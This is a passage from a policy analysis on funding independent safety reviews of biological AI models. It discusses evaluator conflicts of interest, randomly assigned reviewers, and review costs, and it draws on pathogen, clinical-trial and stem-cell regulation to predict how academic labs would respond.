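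AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded in 2026 to promote outside auditing, also accepts free use of models from frontier developers, but no money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain if audits became common, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

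| Organisation | Cash from AI developers | Donations from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses them from frontier companies |
| AVERI | Refuses it from frontier developers | No policy found |
| SecureBio | Asks some for-profit firms to cover costs | No policy found |
| Transluce | Allows it, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | 38% of 2025 revenue, from Anthropic and OpenAI staff |

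An evaluator that refuses cash is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep that access. They also think banning payments that depend on results is not enough, since an evaluator may still hope for future work. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which auditors don't depend financially on the companies they audit. Six large companies have promised to hire their own auditors by the same date, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues want to replace.

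### Whether university labs exert the same pressure

A university lab might buy one review every few years, so a reviewer that offended it would lose little future business. The reviewer also depends less on the lab for continued access to a model that the lab plans to publish openly. A lab that gives its model away has no sales at stake, though it may badly want to publish in a leading journal before a rival does. In the bond study, S&P's ratings did not rise where the conflict was small, which supports the idea that smaller stakes mean less bias.

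The Gujarat study is a reason for caution. The plants were small or medium-sized and each bought one cheap audit a year, so no single plant had much power over an auditor. But an auditor known for leniency could attract many plants. University labs talk to one another at least as much as factory owners do, and they would soon know which reviewer was the most lenient.

Lack of money could be a worse problem than commercial pressure. Plants in Gujarat paid about 60% of what a proper audit cost. At the same ratio, a lab would pay $36,000 for a review that costs $60,000 to do properly, and the reviewer would probably cut back on the slow work of retraining the model to see whether its safeguards survive. A lab with little to spend may choose a cheap review without intending to hide anything.

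Personal ties are also harder to avoid in a small field. The person best qualified to review a protein model may have trained in the lab that built it, or may hope the lab's leader will support a future grant application. A reviewer could also be a competitor who would benefit from a delay. These conflicts exist even if the government pays, so reviewers should have to disclose recent co-authors, employers and competing projects.

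### Separating payment from choice

Developers could pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers. A lab or company would pay the fixed price into a pool, and the pool's manager would randomly assign a qualified reviewer with no conflict of interest. Governments, funders and donors could pay into the same pool. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund for general-purpose AI, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

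The pool would become the reviewers' main customer, providing a share of their income far above any 10% or 15% limit. Its manager should therefore have no stake in whether models pass, and should have to keep paying reviewers who reach unwelcome conclusions. Reviewers need not rotate immediately. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and a reviewer who had already built tests for one model could sensibly review its next version.

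The pool would also need repeat checks. Checking 20% of 40 full reviews would mean eight repeat checks a year, which would cost $480,000 for computer tests alone, or 8% of a $6 million programme. A reviewer who slanted five reviews would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked.

Checking a model review is harder than checking a pollution reading. A second reviewer can rerun the same tests and compare the scores, but two honest experts may disagree about how much danger a score indicates. An accuracy bonus should therefore depend only on results that others can reproduce. If it also rewarded agreement on the final judgement, reviewers might give the conventional answer instead of their own.

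Random assignment also needs enough reviewers to choose from. The British government received at most three bids for each of its comparable contracts, and a conflict of interest might rule out one of three bidders. Choosing randomly between the other two would still stop the lab from picking its reviewer. In Gujarat, the colleges that made the checks never competed with the auditors for audits, so they had less reason to protect or undermine them. Two government institutes, CAISI and its British counterpart, could similarly check a sample of the reviews by private organisations. Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check, so the two institutes should also check some of each other's work.

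## How review costs would affect where and whether models are built

Even an honest review does little good if labs respond by abandoning useful models or releasing risky ones from another country. Nobody seems to have measured how academic developers would react to a review fee. The nearest evidence comes from earlier rules on dangerous pathogens, drug trials and stem cells, which made research harder or more expensive. Some academic research declined, probably more because of paperwork, delay and lost funding than because of fees. Well-funded universities recovered fastest, and free help may have protected academics in Denmark.

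### What a review would add to a project's budget

Labs plan models one project at a time, so the table compares the three estimated prices of a review with the budget of a single project. The first two budgets are hypothetical. The third is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the largest biology-specific training runs cost in the high millions of dollars.

| Project | Budget | $60,000 review on a computer | $210,000 review with laboratory tests | $660,000 review with new computer tests |
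|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab project | $250,000 | 24% | 84% | 264% |
| Consortium model | $1.5 million | 4% | 14% | 44% |
| Large training run | $8 million | 0.8% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

Only about one model in 20 would need a full review, but labs can partly predict whether theirs will. A lab that models farm-animal genes can expect to pay nothing, while a lab that trains on human viruses might expect a 50% chance of a full review. At the average price of $97,500, the virus lab's expected bill would be about $49,000, or a fifth of the small project's budget.

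Delay also costs money. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher costs a lab $90,000 a year. If the researcher could do nothing else during a review, a two-month wait would cost $15,000 and a year in a queue would cost $90,000, more than the computer-based review itself. In practice the researcher would work on something else, so the cost would be lower. But a year's wait would take up half of a two-year grant, and a student may need the publication to graduate. Delay would cause these problems even if somebody else paid the reviewer.

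A lab that wanted to avoid review costs could drop the project, keep the model private, or release it before the rule took effect. It could also adapt an existing model, find a company to pay, or let a foreign partner lead.

### Pathogen research after the 2001 anthrax letters

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who could possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that keep them must register, and the government vets the people who handle them. Dias and colleagues (2010), at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how many papers each million dollars of research funding produced before and after 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Morse (2015) gives their main figures in *Pathogen Security*.

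| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper rose even for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, a paper became about 3.7 times as expensive for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

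Morse doubts that the rules caused all of this remaining difference. The study didn't account for changes in the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original US controls in the 1990s and may be inclined to defend them, but the objections are reasonable. Funding also rose after 2001, and new laboratories may take years to produce papers.

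The field grew despite the cost, with markedly more papers published per year. New scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay. CMU Portugal's summary of the study, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), reports no mass exodus of US scientists. International collaboration fell for anthrax research but not for Ebola research.

In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers who worked with the listed pathogens said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. A funder that required model reviews without paying for them would also shift the cost to research budgets. But a secure laboratory, unlike a review, is a continuing expense, and rising budgets helped pathogen researchers absorb it.

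### Academic drug trials under the EU directive

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive is a closer match for model review because it required outside approval before a study could begin. Every drug trial needed authorisation from a national authority and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. The directive, adopted in 2001 and due to take effect in May 2004, held universities to the same quality standard as drug companies.

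Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, compared the average number of applications in six countries in the three years before and after each applied the directive. The table omits Germany because Hartmann puts its earlier split of applications between companies and academics in brackets, apparently to mark the figures as estimates.

| Country | Non-commercial applications per year, before and after | Change | Change in company applications |
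|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | +11% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | −13% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | +25% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | −18% |
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | −57% | −12% |

The changes in non-commercial trials in Spain and the Netherlands could be chance. The fall in Britain is too large to be chance, but the directive wasn't its only cause. British hospitals also added approvals of their own and differed in their attitudes to legal liability, which complicated trials at several sites.

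Academic trials increased in Italy under the same directive. The government waived academics' fees for ethics committees and the national authority, and helped pay for the drugs. It also put a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research. This resembles a user fee with an academic waiver, except that much of the money paid for research instead of review. In 2009 another Italian decree set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions then limited how many trials their staff could start, and academic trials fell for the first time in years.

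In Denmark, the directive seems to have made little difference. Academic applications fell from 147 in 1993 to 86 in 2005, then rose to 107 in 2006. *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark* (Berendt, Håkansson and colleagues, 2008) found that academic and company trials had declined together since 1993, with no noticeable change after 2004. Anyone who compared only the years just before and after the directive might have blamed it for a decline that began much earlier. Hartmann's data begin in 2001, so they can't rule out a similar earlier decline elsewhere.

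Berendt and colleagues suggest that Danish academics coped because their universities had set up support units in 1999 that gave them free help in meeting the quality standard. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU’s Clinical Trial Directive ‘put no brake on trials’* (2008), the team also believes the units explain why academic research fared better in Denmark than in Austria. This is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

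Other evidence is less reassuring. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports that the number of academic drug trials in Finland fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010. According to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*, the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, a large independent trial network, reported that after the directive it started 63% fewer trials and its costs rose by 85%. A review with laboratory tests would raise the cost of the small project in the budget table by almost the same percentage.

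Fees probably explain little of the decline in academic trials. The European Forum for Good Clinical Practice's *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009) found that ethics committees charged much less for academic trials than for company trials, and that the academic fee rose only slightly between 2003 and 2007. This finding is tentative because few committees answered the survey. National authorities were also deciding faster, taking 49 days on average by 2007. Academics mainly reported more work and a longer wait before they could enrol their first patient.

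### Stem-cell research after the 2001 funding limits

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines, but had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research. Because the policy was a condition on grants, it is useful evidence of how labs might respond to review required by funders.

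Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the policy prevented. They counted the later papers that cited 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating US authors from foreign ones. As a control, they did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also began to grow rapidly in 1998, largely in the United States, and the policy didn't affect it. If the US share of citing papers fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

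The study found that US output was 35% to 40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading US research universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006. Papers by purely American teams fell most, while those with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

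Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 1,847 publications. US scientists contributed to 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells and 34% of those on RNA interference, so the policy seems to have had no significant effect on total US output. Within the US, research shifted to states that funded it. American scientists also worked more with colleagues abroad. They were 3.9 times as likely to collaborate with scientists in countries with flexible rules as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two other fields.

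Both studies found an early lag and a later recovery, but they differ on how important the lag was. Vakili and colleagues counted all papers up to 2010, few of which appeared before 2004, so even a large early drop would barely change the total. For a student with a three-year grant, the early drop would matter most.

Uncertainty may have caused part of the shortfall. Furman and colleagues found that US output was already about half the expected level in 2001, probably too soon for the August announcement to be the cause. California Healthline's *Survey* describes how 370 stem-cell researchers responded to a later temporary ban on federal funding. Fifty said they were delaying their plans, and 34 were moving away from the field. A review rule with unclear criteria could have a similar effect on labs that would have passed easily.

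### How much of the effect would come from fees

None of these cases isolates the effect of a fee. Pathogen researchers faced security requirements, European clinical trial researchers mainly faced paperwork and legal duties, and American stem-cell scientists lost access to funding. Italy's fee waiver came with new research money, so nobody can tell how much the waiver achieved by itself.

Someone else can pay the review fee, but the lab still has to do the paperwork. If the postdoctoral researcher spent four weeks answering a reviewer's questions, a free review would still cost the lab about $7,000. Danish-style support units could reduce this work. No subsidy can remove a recommendation to withhold the model, which acts as a ban on open release.

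The three cases give a rough range for the possible losses. Suppose universities would otherwise release 30 models a year that need a full review. If that number fell by as much as British academic trials did, universities would release 17 fewer models. A fall as large as the average shortfall in US stem-cell research would mean about 11 fewer, and the Danish result would imply no loss. Seventeen models would be about 2% of the assumed 800 that developers release each year, but the loss would matter more if those models included the best tools for designing vaccines.

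### Early release and adapted models

German drug sponsors hurried to file trial applications before new rules took effect in August 2004. The main German agency had received 1,300 to 1,400 trial notifications a year before 2004. It received 1,735 applications in 2004 and about 1,200 a year afterward. Hartmann attributes the rush to sponsors expecting more work and higher costs under the new rules.

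A model developer could avoid a review requirement by uploading the weights before it takes effect, which could be done in an afternoon. Lawmakers could discourage this by applying the requirement to any flagged model released after they announce it, if reviewers are ready to start.

Researchers may also switch to work that is less strictly regulated. A society of children's cancer specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland ran 33 drug trials under the main German rules in 2002 and two in 2017. Over the same period, its clinical registries, which collect patient data, rose from one to 28, according to *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients*. Other causes may have contributed to this shift over the 15 years.

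The equivalent for a protein designer would be to adapt an existing open model instead of training a new one. About one in five biological models is already an adaptation, and *AI and biosecurity* notes that adapting a model is often much cheaper than training a large one. If only new models needed review, a fee would make adaptation even more attractive. The free triage suggested earlier for retrained models would remove most of this incentive.

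### Whether projects would move abroad

US researchers have dominated the field. Bloomfield and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, examined 59 papers on biological models. Researchers based in the US were authors on 58% of the papers, those in Britain on 19%, and those in China and Germany on 14% each. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US-based author.

In Epoch AI's newer and much larger dataset, the United States and China together produce most models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland contribute much smaller shares. These figures don't prove that China's share has grown, because Epoch AI covers more kinds of model and records where an organisation has its headquarters rather than where each author works.

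Moving a lab to avoid a $60,000 fee would make little sense, because its staff would need new jobs and visas and its leader might lose grants worth far more. In the historical cases, researchers also collaborated across borders more than they emigrated. But many projects wouldn't have to move anyone to avoid the fee. Of the 865 models whose developers Epoch AI could identify, 249 (29%) involved organisations from more than one country. At that rate, about 12 of the 40 models flagged each year would already have a foreign partner.

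Such a project could name the foreign partner as lead institution and release the model from the partner's website. The code would be the same, and the American scientists could still be authors. A rule that applied only to the lead institution would therefore be easy to avoid. A better rule would require review if any American institution made a substantial contribution or any American research funder supported the work. Foreign labs might then be slower to accept American partners, especially if reviews took a long time.

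Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to harmonise their rules so that developers can't simply choose the country with the weakest ones. They add that countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation first, even if that makes the rules somewhat less uniform. The main host countries could start by agreeing to accept one another's reviews, which would also save an international project from paying for review twice.

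### Why academics want to release their models

Keeping a model private may hurt a university scientist's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that these committees reward publications, open code and open weights. They took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and most still wouldn't give similar credit for a model that only approved users can access.

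This reward for openness gives labs a reason to accept a review if passing lets them publish openly. It also means that an unfavourable finding would hurt a lab more than the fee would, so a lab that expects one may avoid the project or publish before anyone can object. Universities could reduce this pressure by counting a completed review and a well-run access system towards promotion, which would cost them almost nothing.

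Many labs already withhold their weights. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of models, open training code for 28% and open training data for 46%. But withholding weights offers little protection if the lab publishes the code and data needed to recreate them. The smallest training runs take about a day on one graphics processor, so at $3 an hour, someone with the code and data could rebuild such a model for about $72. A review rule that covered only weights would encourage labs to publish the code and data instead and skip the review.

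### Partnerships with companies

A lab that can't afford a review could ask a company to pay, perhaps in return for exclusive rights. Stem-cell scientists turned to companies when federal money was restricted. James Thomson's pioneering group at the University of Wisconsin continued to receive funding from the biotechnology company Geron, and Harvard's stem-cell institute later won a five-year, $25 million research grant from GlaxoSmithKline.

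Biological AI was moving towards industry before anyone proposed charging for reviews. Teran reports that the developers of Boltz, a widely used open model, have agreed to train models on Pfizer's private data. Isomorphic Labs credits private data and methods for much of the improvement in its latest drug-design system. Bloomfield and colleagues expected companies to build a growing share of leading models as training became more expensive. A review fee would add little to these pressures for most labs, but it could be decisive for a small lab with a flagged model.

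Such a move wouldn't necessarily make the public less safe. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND's Steph Guerra says open tools, including academic ones, are more worrying than companies' private tools because companies already restrict access. A dangerous model might therefore be safer inside a company. But other scientists couldn't check it or build on it, and Teran warns that governments would know less about what private models can do. For the many harmless models, the public would lose the benefits of openness and gain almost no safety.

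### Probable responses to each payment arrangement

No country has tried any of these arrangements for biological models, so the responses in the table are inferences from the earlier cases.

| Arrangement | Probable response from university labs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | Small labs avoid projects likely to be flagged, keep models private or seek company money | Italy's insurance rule, costs at the cancer trial network |
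| Government-funded review | Most continue, but some publish through a foreign partner if queues are long | Denmark's free support units |
| Funder-mandated review without money | Rich universities turn to donors, while others cut experiments or drop projects | US stem-cell limits, security upgrades for pathogen research |
| Funder-mandated review with money | Most continue, except where a grant ends or a project has no grant | No close precedent among the three cases |
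| User fees with academic waivers | University labs continue, while some companies try to release models through them | Italy's fee waivers and industry levy |

Making developers pay for review would probably cause the largest loss of academic models, because it adds a fee to the burdens that every arrangement imposes. Relocation is harder to predict. A long queue for a free review could push more projects abroad than a quick review that costs $60,000, particularly in fields where several groups are racing to publish. Large universities would probably cope with any arrangement, as they did with the stem-cell limits.

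A government could test these predictions with Furman and colleagues' method. It would record how many models of each kind its universities released before the rule began, then compare the trend for flagged kinds with the trends for exempt kinds and for the same flagged kinds abroad. The count would have to start several years before the rule, because the Danish figures show how easily people can blame a new rule for a decline that had already begun.
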